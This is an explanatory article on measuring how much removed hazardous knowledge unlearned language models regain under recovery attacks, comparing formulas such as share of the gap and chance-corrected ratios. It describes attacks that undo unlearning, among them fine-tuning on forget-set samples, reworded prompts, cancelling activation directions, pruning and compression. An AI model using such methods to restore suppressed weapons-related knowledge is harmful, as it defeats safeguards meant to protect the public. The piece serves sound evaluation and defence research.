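# Measuring how much unlearned hazardous knowledge a language model recovers

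## What does it mean to recover part of what a model was made to forget?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, stores knowledge in billions of numerical weights, so a developer cannot simply find and delete an entry on smallpox. Developers therefore train the model further, which should make it worse at one subject without affecting the others. A recovery attack is any later intervention on the unlearned model meant to bring the removed knowledge back. Such attacks often succeed, though often only in part, and researchers usually report the amount recovered as a percentage.

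*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces early interest in unlearning to data-protection law, under which a company might have to erase one person's records from a model as well as from a database. Ideally, the altered model would be indistinguishable from one retrained on the same data with the target removed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a model that learned from trillions of words, so researchers instead test whether the altered model still answers questions about the removed material.

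### Why refusal is not enough

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still have the knowledge, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get past the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model is inherently safer, because jailbreaking it can't bring out knowledge it no longer has. Removing dangerous texts before training would be a cleaner solution, but developers would have to retrain the model, and a customer could put the material back by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

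Li and colleagues' argument covers the case where a company keeps the weights on its own servers, lets customers query and perhaps fine-tune the model, and applies unlearning just before it serves the resulting model. They concede that malicious users can trivially reintroduce what unlearning removed if anyone can download the weights. Much of the later work on recovery tests those downloadable models, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between the original claims and the later attacks.

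The meaning of recovery depends on whether the knowledge was really gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly, using the example of the World Health Organization's founding in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases. If they do, they still contain information about the date, however badly the model answers questions about it. Deeb and Roger call such knowledge hidden.

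### Two ways to make a model forget

Every method below starts from a forget set, the texts or questions that contain the knowledge to be removed. Most also use a retain set, material on which the model should behave as before. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which they had written their test questions as the forget set, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared a retain set of general biology texts, but found that unlearning worked better with Wikitext because the model tended to relearn from the biology texts what it had just unlearned.

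The first family of methods raises the loss on the forget set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Ordinary training lowers it, and gradient ascent flips the sign to raise it. Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point and can ruin the whole model. Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, therefore also trains the model to keep its loss low on the retain set. It minimises −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set), where α sets how much the retained material counts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler method, NPO, which minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β). Here p is the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting the developer picks. Once p has fallen far below p₀, the expression is near zero and the push to lower p further fades. Without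 the 1 inside the logarithm, the formula would reduce to gradient ascent. *UPCORE* (2025) found NPO stable but very slow to train.

The second family scrambles the model's internal representations. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers for every word, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, pushes the activations on forget-set text towards one fixed random direction and makes them much larger. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The later layers then receive unusable noise on dangerous subjects. Because RMU changes the weights of only three layers, Li and colleagues suspected that it may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it. *LLM GAT*, a public collection of 64 unlearned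 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced with eight methods, includes methods from both families.

### The test: WMDP

Most of the figures in this field come from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from models of how an attacker might proceed, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the whole cost more than $200,000. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page gives 4,157 questions. That was the first release, and a few early results rest on it.)

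RMU appeared to work very well on this test. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU was less selective on subjects close to the hazardous material. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary coursework, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

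The public questions are a proxy that covers precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself help people build them. Li and colleagues checked this proxy against 122 biology questions that their experts had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on those was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on the more dangerous material, at least for one model and one method.

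A multiple-choice score does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model can hold every fact and still be unable to reason through the steps of a real project, and choosing the right answer is little evidence that it would explain the subject usefully to someone doing the work. Li and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they think a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge. This seems right for a model that nobody has altered. It is much less certain for an unlearned model, because the unlearning was meant to lower the score and may have removed only the model's ability to express knowledge it still has.

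Some of the questions also don't test hazardous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. A perfectly targeted method would leave the model's knowledge of those 20 intact. The paper estimated that its model's accuracy should then fall from 58% to about 30%, which is still somewhat above guessing.

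### Ways of getting it back

Fine-tuning is the most common recovery attack and generally the strongest. Li and colleagues reported that it worked against their own method, with the model's score recovering after further training on the cybersecurity forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that an RMU version of Zephyr regained about 28 percentage points from near chance, and that the methods that looked best before the attack allowed the most recovery after it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against fine-tuning at a range of learning rates, and none withstood it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) claims better resistance for its own new method, whose accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 26% after three passes of retraining, while NPO's rose from 26% to 51%.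 But three passes is a modest attack, so the new method may still fail against a stronger one.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The attacker rewords the question or has a computer search for a string of text that gets the model to answer. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested the first, milder approach by rewriting WMDP questions as poems or conversations and padding them with irrelevant text.

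Other attacks cancel the pattern of activations that unlearning introduced, or prune the few weights that seem to enforce the forgetting. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that such attacks, like fine-tuning, often bring models from the RMU family back to near their original accuracy. It also found that an attack aimed at biology can restore some cybersecurity knowledge, which is easier to explain if one disturbance was hiding both bodies of knowledge than if each had been erased separately.

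Compression is unusual in this group because no one has to intend harm by it. Developers routinely shrink models before release, such as by storing each weight with fewer digits. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a small project on the forum LessWrong, builds on earlier evidence that storing weights this way can reverse some unlearning, and tests other standard ways of shrinking a model.

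### Four numbers, and why yes or no will not do

Any of these experiments can be described with four accuracies: the original model's (o), the unlearned model's (u), the attacked model's after a recovery attack (r), and that of pure guessing (c), called the chance floor. On four-choice questions the chance floor is 25%, so a model that scores 25% has no visible knowledge, and one that scores 28% has only a little.

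The scores must all come from the same test, given in the same way. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* reports 51% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a held-out part of the biology questions, while *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another LessWrong post, reports 73.2% for the same model on WMDP-Bio. Combining an o from one with an r from the other would give a meaningless result.

Łucki and colleagues ran several attacks on Zephyr, for which o was 64.4% on the biology questions. For comparison, they included a version they had trained only to refuse, using a method called DPO. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for ignorance.

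| Biology accuracy, % (o = 64.4, c = 25) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (u) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Computer-optimised prompts | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

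The three models look alike before the attacks. Afterwards, RMU recovers anywhere from almost nothing to slightly more than the original score, and under the heavier attacks it recovers more than the model that had only learned to refuse. NPO resists these attacks better, but all three models recovered fully when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,000 retain-set samples, which by construction do not overlap with the forget set.

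Łucki and colleagues use a yes-or-no rule: unlearning has failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without teaching the model the material again. This rule is sensible for security guarantees, since an attacker needs only one way in. But it is a poor measure for a developer choosing between methods, who would want to know the difference between RMU at 64.7% and NPO at 47.4%, since both simply count as failures.

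In the LessWrong post on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU lowered the model's accuracy from 73.2% to 28.0%. The post tested attacks that cancel a direction in the activations, and the best of them raised accuracy to 53.9%. That is more than twice the level of guessing but still 19 points below the original, so it would be wrong to say that the model had either kept or lost its knowledge. The missing part was not necessarily destroyed, since a stronger attack might have recovered more of it.

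On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, those percentages would come to about 932 right answers at the start, 356 after unlearning and 686 after the attack. Guessing alone would get about 318. The post puts the share of the loss that was recovered at 57%, but this figure depends on what one subtracts and what one divides by. The totals also don't show whether the 686 questions answered correctly after the attack were all among the original 932. Nor do they show whether a model that has returned to 54% on a multiple-choice test would give someone attempting a harmful task any more real help than the model at 28%.

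## How is the recovered share calculated, and why do published formulas disagree?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the biology questions was 73.2% before unlearning with RMU, 28.0% after it and 53.9% after the attack. Three different formulas turn these accuracies into recoveries of 57%, 60% and 74%. All three results are calculated correctly, but a reader often has to search a paper to find out which formula the researchers used.

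### Raw gain and the share of the gap

The simplest measure is the raw gain, r − u, in percentage points. For RMU it is 53.9 − 28.0 = 25.9 points. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report it for every method they test, next to the attacked model's accuracy. A gain of 0 means the attack recovered nothing, but the gain that counts as full recovery varies between models. It equals o − u, which depends on how much the original model knew and how much of that unlearning removed. A gain of 26 points is a little over half of the 45 points that the RMU model lost, but it would be full recovery for a model that had lost 26.

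The share of the gap recovered is the gain divided by the loss, (r − u) / (o − u). For RMU that is 25.9 / 45.2, or 57%. A share of 0 means the attacked model scores the same as the unlearned model, and 1 means it scores the same as the original.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023) uses the same formula for a different problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a strong model on answers supplied by a weaker one and measured how much the strong model outperformed the weaker one. Their "performance gap recovered" replaces u with the weak model's accuracy and o with the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct answers. In both settings, the researchers suspect that a model can do more than it shows and want to know how much of that hidden ability an intervention brings out.

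The share of the gap needs no separate correction for guessing, at least while all three accuracies are at or above chance, because subtracting the 25-point chance floor from o, u and r leaves both differences unchanged.

### Ratios of accuracies, and what guessing does to them

Deeb and Roger define Recovery Rate as the accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same attack, without subtracting anything from either. A value of 1 means that the two models are equally accurate after the attack.

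They also attack the original model because their attack is further training on related questions, which might improve even a model that had never gone through unlearning. For example, if the training lifted the original from 73% to 78% and brought the unlearned model up to 73% (these numbers are invented), the recovered share would be 100% of the untouched original's accuracy but 94% of the equally trained original's. Their abstract calls the figure a percentage of the "pre-unlearning accuracy", which most readers would take to mean the untouched model's, so the formula in the body of the paper is the better one to use.

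Any such ratio is misleading at the low end, because a model scores 0 only if it gets every question wrong, while guessing gets a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 73.2%, a model that guesses on every question has an accuracy ratio of 25 / 73.2, or 34%. Even if a developer erased all of the model's knowledge of the subject, about a third of it would still count as "recovered". This floor is c / o, so it also depends on the original model's score. It is 28% for an original that scores 90% and 50% for one that scores 50%. Accuracy ratios from models with different starting scores are therefore not on the same scale.

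Failing to correct for guessing distorts low ratios most. Deeb and Roger found ratios above 88% for facts learned in the model's original training, but below 35% for two unlearning methods on a set of invented birthdays. Their questions have four options, so guessing alone would give a ratio of at least 25%, even if the original model were perfect. A ratio of 35% therefore means almost no recovery, though it looks like about a third. High ratios change less. For the Llama model, a ratio of 88% would mean an accuracy of 64.4%, and correcting for guessing lowers the ratio to 82%.

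The usual way to take it out is the chance-corrected ratio, (r − c) / (o − c). It follows from a crude picture of how a model answers. Say that the model knows a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

The value of k is 64% for the original Llama model, 4% for the RMU version, and 39% for the attacked RMU version. Dividing the attacked model's k by the original's cancels the 1 − c and gives the chance-corrected ratio, which is 60% here. This ratio is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that matches the original.

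Real models also have partial knowledge, which this picture leaves out. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will get half of them right without knowing any of the answers, yet the formula gives k = 1/3, as if it knew a third of them. So k is not exactly the share of answers the model knows. The correction is still justified, because a score of 25%, which guessing alone would give, should not count as knowledge.

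The chance-corrected ratio and the share of the gap are easy to confuse, since both run from 0 to 1 and both end at the original model. They start from different places. The chance-corrected ratio counts everything the attacked model knows, including whatever unlearning failed to remove. The share counts only what came back. If f is the fraction of knowledge that unlearning left in place, (u − c) / (o − c), and S is the share of the gap, then

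chance-corrected ratio = f + (1 − f) × S.

When unlearning reduces a model's performance to chance, f is 0 and the two measures are equal. The more knowledge unlearning leaves in the model, the further the chance-corrected ratio rises above the share.

### Dividing one method's gain by another's

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, also use the term "recovery rate", but for a different quantity from Deeb and Roger's. Their method splits the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. They hope that each stage suppresses knowledge by a different mechanism, so that an attacker who retrains the model on C undoes only the last mechanism and A stays hidden.

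To see whether layering helps, they divide the raw gain of the layered version by the raw gain of the ordinary version under the same attack:

(layered r − layered u) / (ordinary r − ordinary u).

A ratio of 0 means the attack restores nothing to the layered model, 1 means both models regain the same number of points, and anything above 1 means the layered model regains more. The formula doesn't include the original model's score, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the lost knowledge returned. A ratio of 0.5 could mean 5 points against 10 or 20 against 40.

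Qian and colleagues add a rule that raises any unlearned accuracy below chance (0.25) to 0.25 before the calculation. This can change the ratio substantially. In one of their tests on WMDP, they retrained on part C and tested on part A. Accuracy rose from 27% to 43% with ordinary RMU and from 15% to 26% with layered RMU. Without the rule, the ratio of the layered gain to the ordinary gain is 11 / 16, or 0.69, and layering looks like a modest improvement. With the rule, the layered model's gain is measured from 25%, so it is only one point, and the ratio drops to 0.06.

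They apply the floor because a very low starting score would otherwise inflate the recovery, and for judging safety this seems right. A model that scores 26% is no more useful to an attacker than random guessing, wherever it started. But the floor also hides evidence of remaining knowledge. On a part with about 245 questions, luck alone would rarely produce a score as low as 15%, so the model was probably putting less weight on the right answers than on the wrong ones. That would be hard to do without some remaining information about which answers are right. The scores before the floor is applied are therefore more useful for checking whether the knowledge has left the weights.

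### The same four models under every formula

The direction-cancelling attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a good test case because it raised the scores of four unlearned versions of the same model, all with o = 73.2. These were made with RMU, NPO, ILU-RMU (a variant of RMU) and IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. Two other versions, made with GradDiff and a variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery. The accuracy ratio below uses the original model's accuracy without the attack, because no accuracy is available for an original model under the same attack. The last column gives Qian and colleagues' ratio with RMU as the reference. Their floor makes no difference here because every unlearned model scores above 25%.

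| Method | u, % | r, % | Raw gain, points | Share of the gap | Accuracy ratio | Chance-corrected ratio | Gain relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 57% | 74% | 60% | 1.00 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 23.6 | 61% | 79% | 68% | 0.91 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 29.8 | 64% | 77% | 65% | 1.15 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 7.2 | 19% | 58% | 35% | 0.28 |

IDK-AP shows the widest spread. It recovered 19% of the gap, but its accuracy ratio is 58%, and a headline could use either number. Most of the difference existed before the attack, when IDK-AP's accuracy ratio was already 48% (34.9 / 73.2). The attack added only ten percentage points. The chance-corrected ratio of 35% lies between the two because it counts the roughly one-fifth of the model's knowledge that unlearning had left in place.

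The formulas also disagree about which method held up worst. By raw gain, NPO recovered most, then RMU, then ILU-RMU. By share of the gap, NPO is still first with 64%, but ILU-RMU moves ahead of RMU with 61%. By either of the ratios to the original, ILU-RMU comes first and NPO second, because the attacked ILU-RMU model simply has the higher score, 57.9% against 56.4%. It had also started almost eight points higher, so it needed to regain less to get there. (The NPO model wrote incoherent text throughout, so there is some doubt that its 56.4% reflects knowledge at all.)

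ILU-RMU did worse than RMU by every measure except raw gains, which were 9% smaller, and Qian and colleagues' ratio, which is built from raw gains. It did worse because it forgot less in the first place. A developer who read only the raw gains would conclude that it was a slight improvement on RMU.

### When unlearning was weak

One problem with unlearning that barely lowers a model's score is that the share of the gap becomes unstable. Each extra point in r adds 1 / (o − u) to the share. For RMU on Llama, with a gap of 45 points, that is about 2 percentage points. If another method had lowered the score only from 73.2% to 68.2%, each extra point in r would add 20 percentage points, so a few questions could change the share greatly. If unlearning had no effect on the score, the share would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

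The share can also go above 1. Rewriting it as

S = 1 + (r − o) / (o − u)

shows when this happens: the attacked model beats the original, and the smaller the gap, the more each point of excess inflates the result. Xiao and colleagues' biology results contain two such cases. Their original model scored 64.0%. A version unlearned by gradient ascent fell to 29.0% and rose to 69.0% after retraining on the rest of the forget set, which is a share of 114%. NPO went from 25.9% to 66.7%, or 107%. Unlearning had worked well on both by the usual standard, so the gaps are wide. With a gap of 10 points, the same excess of 5 points would have given 150%.

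A model can't recover more than it lost, so a share above 100% is a sign that the attack did something besides recovery, such as teaching the model new material or how to handle the test. Capping such figures at 100% would be a mistake, because an attack that can lift a model 5 points above the original may have added a similar number of points to the models that ended up below it. Deeb and Roger's denominator is meant for this situation, but Xiao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an original model after the same retraining.

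The other problem is that weak unlearning makes a method look more robust than it is. Xiao and colleagues also tested questions about the years of historical events, on which the original model scored 68.4%. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 46.1%, and the attack raised it to 64.0%. With sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an add-on meant to make unlearning more robust, the score fell to 25.8%, and the attack raised it to 63.7%. The two attacked models score almost the same, but the raw gains are 18.0 and 37.9 points, so by that measure plain gradient ascent looks twice as robust. The shares of the gap recovered are closer, at 80% and 89%, but still favour plain gradient ascent. Whenever two attacked models reach the same score below the original's, the one that had forgotten less gets the lower share.

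Qian and colleagues' ratio has the same problem. In one test, they retrained the models on the source texts for part C and measured accuracy on part B. Layered RMU and the layered version of another method, SimNPO, ended at 42%, and the ordinary versions at 44%, so an attacker would see no difference between the two methods. But the ratio is 0.88 for layered RMU and 0.51 for layered SimNPO, because layered SimNPO started at 32% and the other three models at 24%.

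### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Xiao and colleagues propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), based on the finding that unlearning mainly changes a model along the few directions that account for most of the variation in its activations, and that fine-tuning easily reverses these changes. MCU therefore changes the model along directions where the activations vary little.

On the cybersecurity questions, a model unlearned with an existing combination of techniques, MLP Breaking with CIR, went from 20.2% to 37.2% under attack, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU added, the model went from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7. The gain was 11 points smaller with MCU, but about half of that difference comes from the starting scores, which were almost 6 points apart. Nearly 5 points of the gain without MCU only brought the model from below chance up to chance.

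For a fairer comparison, they ran both versions up to the same limit on damage to general language ability, measured by loss on Wikipedia text. They saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data, attacked each copy, and compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

| Matched comparison | u, % | r, % | Raw gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
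| Cybersecurity, with MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| Biology, without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| Biology, with MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 |

MCU still has an advantage, but on cybersecurity it is now between 6 and 7 points. Applying Qian and colleagues' floor to the unmatched scores gives nearly the same result, with the existing combination gaining 12.2 points and a difference of 6.5. The close agreement between the two corrections may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the low starting score caused much of the original exaggeration.

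Matching works because the formulas can rank methods differently only when the starting scores differ. If two versions of one model have the same o, u and c, every formula in this section is a straight line that rises with r, so they all put the methods in the same order. Matching requires many attacks, one for every saved copy. Some pairs of methods may also have no matching copies, for instance if one method can't get near chance without ruining the model. The match has to include damage to other abilities, as it did here, because a method can reach almost any score on the forget set if that damage is ignored.

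### Levels, shares and scoring rules

Readers can mistake a reported accuracy for a recovered share. The abstract of *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports that one way of padding the questions "recovers 57.3% accuracy" from a model unlearned with ELM, a method for erasing concepts. That figure is the model's accuracy under the attack. The original Zephyr model scored 66.5% and the unlearned one about 30%, so the attack recovered about 75% of the lost accuracy and brought the model to 86% of its original score. In the Llama table, RMU's recovered share also happens to be 57.3% to one decimal place, but the attacked model's accuracy there was 53.9%. Both results could appear in an abstract as 57.3%, although the attack on ELM undid considerably more of the unlearning.

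The same paper shows how a scoring rule can change u. When the researchers scored the text that the models produced, only 40% of the RMU model's answers were a plain A, B, C or D, and about 40% of those were right. They credited every other answer with 25%, as if the model had guessed, which puts the overall accuracy at about 31%. Marking those answers wrong would have lowered the accuracy to 16% and widened the gap to the original model from about 36 points to about 51. Under that rule, a recovery attack that only got the model to answer with a single letter would appear to restore a good deal of knowledge.

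Researchers also define accuracy differently. Most count how often the model's preferred option is the right one, but Xiao and colleagues average the probability that the model gives to the right option. A model that puts 40% on the right answer and 20% on each of the others, for every question, scores 100% by the usual count and 40% by theirs. Guessing scores 25% on both measures, so the chance correction still applies, but u and r must come from the same measure. Averaging probabilities picks up small shifts in confidence that the usual count misses, which is useful for detecting partial recovery, but it makes their figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

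They also define a "Recovery Ratio" that has the same form as the share of the gap but uses the model's activations instead of accuracies. It compares the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack, one direction at a time. For the directions with the most variation, it often exceeds 90%, which means the activations moved most of the way back along those directions. The test score may not have recovered by the same proportion. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified model of training, the ratio grows as 1 − e^(−aσ²T), where σ² is the variation along the direction, T is the number of attack steps and a is a constant. Under that formula, the ratio depends on how long the attack ran, so an attack that reached 50% would have reached a higher figure with more steps.

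### Which formula for which question

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much hazardous knowledge an attacked copy would have, whether the attack recovered it or unlearning never removed it. The chance-corrected ratio, together with r, measures this. The share of the gap can understate it. IDK-AP's share is 19%, but the attacked model has 35% of the original's knowledge because unlearning left some of that knowledge in place.

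The share of the gap is the right measure of whether an unlearning method erased knowledge or only hid it, because it excludes knowledge the method never affected. It is only meaningful when the gap is wide. If the attack involves training, the comparison should also include an original model that has had the same training, as Deeb and Roger's does. A researcher could subtract chance from both the numerator and denominator of their ratio, which would keep that control and remove the misleading floor. The result would probably be the best single number for fine-tuning attacks.

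Qian and colleagues' ratio is a convenient way for a developer to check whether a change to a method has made it more robust, but only if both versions start from about the same accuracy. If they don't, a matched comparison is worth the extra computation. The raw gain is mainly useful for calculating the other measures.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by printing the accuracies next to whatever percentage they prefer. Readers can calculate every measure that involves a single method from o, u, r and c, but they can't work out those accuracies from a percentage. For example, a share of 57% fits the Llama model that went from 28% back to 54%. It would also fit a much weaker model that had fallen from 39% to 25% and climbed back to 33%, which is not much better than guessing.

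## Was old knowledge restored, new knowledge taught, or a damaged model repaired?

All of these formulas count a rise from u to r as recovery, whatever caused it. An attack that trains the model can raise its score in three ways. It can make knowledge that stayed in the weights usable again, which is what people usually mean by recovery. It can teach the model the answers, in which case the same training would also have improved a model that had never known them. Or it can repair damage, because some unlearning leaves a model unable to answer questions on any subject, and almost any sensible training will then help.

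A model that gives hazardous facts after an attack is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but the cause matters for judging the unlearning. If the attack taught the model those facts, the attacker must already have had them, and the unlearning may have worked. The unlearning has failed if a few examples bring back hazardous facts that aren't in those examples.

To rule out teaching, researchers can test the model on facts that the retraining data neither contain nor imply. They can also give the same retraining to a control model that never saw the forget set. To detect repair, they can track accuracy on subjects that nobody tried to remove. Any rise in accuracy on the unlearned subject that these checks can't explain probably comes from restored knowledge.

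### Training on some facts and testing on others

Earlier tests often counted how many training steps or examples a model needed to regain its score. Deeb and Roger objected that these counts have no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. In October 2024 they proposed a design that avoids this problem.

The test starts with a set of facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer unlearns all the facts and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T, with the right answers, and tests it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from what was still in the weights. The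 attack may work because the same unlearning run hid both groups, so training that undoes the hiding for T may also undo it for V.

The developer wants the unlearning method that leaves the best possible attack using T with the lowest average accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger tried only fine-tuning attacks, so a stronger attacker might recover more than they did.

Deeb and Roger built four sets of questions and split each into five parts of 157. Four parts (628 questions) served as T and the fifth as V. Three of the sets test knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. The fourth asks about the random birth years of invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

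Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The main results cover only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The attacker made six passes through T at each of six learning rates, and Deeb and Roger kept the best result on V. They did this for two different choices of V and averaged the two results.

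The Recovery Rate, which compares the attacked model with the original model given the same training, was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on all three sets of facts learned in original training. On the invented birthdays, it was also high for RMU but below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers.

The chance correction lowers the 88% more when the retrained original is less accurate. For illustration, the corrected figure would be 83% if that model scored 80%, 76% if it scored 50%, and 68% if it scored 40%. Sampling error, which Deeb and Roger put at up to about 5.5 points on each accuracy, adds to the uncertainty. If the original scored 50%, an error of that size in the attacked model's score could put the corrected ratio anywhere from 54% to 98%. So no single ratio should be treated as strong evidence, but high ratios for three methods on three sets of facts would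 be hard to explain if most of the knowledge were gone.

### What the split can and cannot detect

The design requires independent facts, which are hard to find. WMDP contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and groups of questions that test one skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and they say that most of those they excluded were probably fine. The design doesn't work for a general ability such as programming, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

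A model that scores low on V may still contain the facts. Unlearning might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case recovering the facts in T would not recover those in V. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this possibility on a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught it birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so that the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn some birthdays while keeping others, which pushed the model to hide particular people's birthdays instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

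This result also helps explain the low figures in the main birthday experiment. The attack can evidently recover birthdays hidden in the weights, even from a model unlearned with GradDiff, so when it failed against GradDiff in the main experiment, the unlearning had probably removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts taught by fine-tuning will make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on hazardous knowledge from original training.

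### Models that never knew

A control model that was never trained on the facts can check the assumption that they are independent. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays, using a Llama model that had never seen any of the invented people. They trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, six points above guessing, but this is the highest of several readings, so luck may account for much of the excess.

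The control is also a better baseline than guessing for judging low recovery ratios. In the test with frozen layers, Deeb and Roger trained the model until it knew 98% of the birthdays. If the original model knew that many, a recovery ratio of 35% would put the attacked model only about three percentage points above a model that had never known any of the answers.

A small error in an early version of the birthday set reversed the conclusion for two of the three methods. A few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names had so large an effect.

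Giving the original model the same training shows whether the attack adds knowledge or test-taking skill beyond what that model already had. Measuring how much of the missing knowledge the attack supplied requires the never-trained control. Suppose an attacker trains on a document that contains the answers to 50 test questions. The original model already knows those answers, so its score hardly changes and the attack appears to teach nothing, even though a never-trained model could learn all 50 from the same document.

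The clearest comparison comes from image recognition, where retraining a model from scratch is practical. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten examples, and accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore added no new knowledge that helped with the forgotten examples, and the whole rise came from restored old knowledge. The result held across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

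The control also shows that the right baseline can be higher than chance. A classifier can recognise some pictures it has never seen because it has learned from similar ones. That presumably explains the 50% here, which even a perfect unlearning method would leave. The same applies to language models, since someone with a good general knowledge of biology would score above the 25% expected from guessing on a hazardous biology exam.

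For knowledge a language model gained in its original training, the control has to be a whole model trained without the hazardous material, which is expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trains such models by filtering the texts before training begins. Its purpose is to build a safer model, but a filtered model can also serve as a control. If the same attack raised the filtered model's score as much as the unlearned model's, the attack would have taught new knowledge. For invented facts, any ordinary model can be the control because none has seen them, but Deeb and Roger's results for invented facts differed from those for ordinary knowledge.

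### When the model was broken

A model that gradient ascent has ruined answers every question no better than chance, including the hazardous ones, so it gets a perfect score for forgetting.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* separates this case from targeted forgetting by testing three kinds of material: the forget set, neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general knowledge. For hazardous knowledge, it tests the neighbouring subjects with ordinary exam questions in virology, college biology and computer security, and general knowledge with the rest of MMLU. The paper used a deliberately small attack on most of its unlearned models, with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set.

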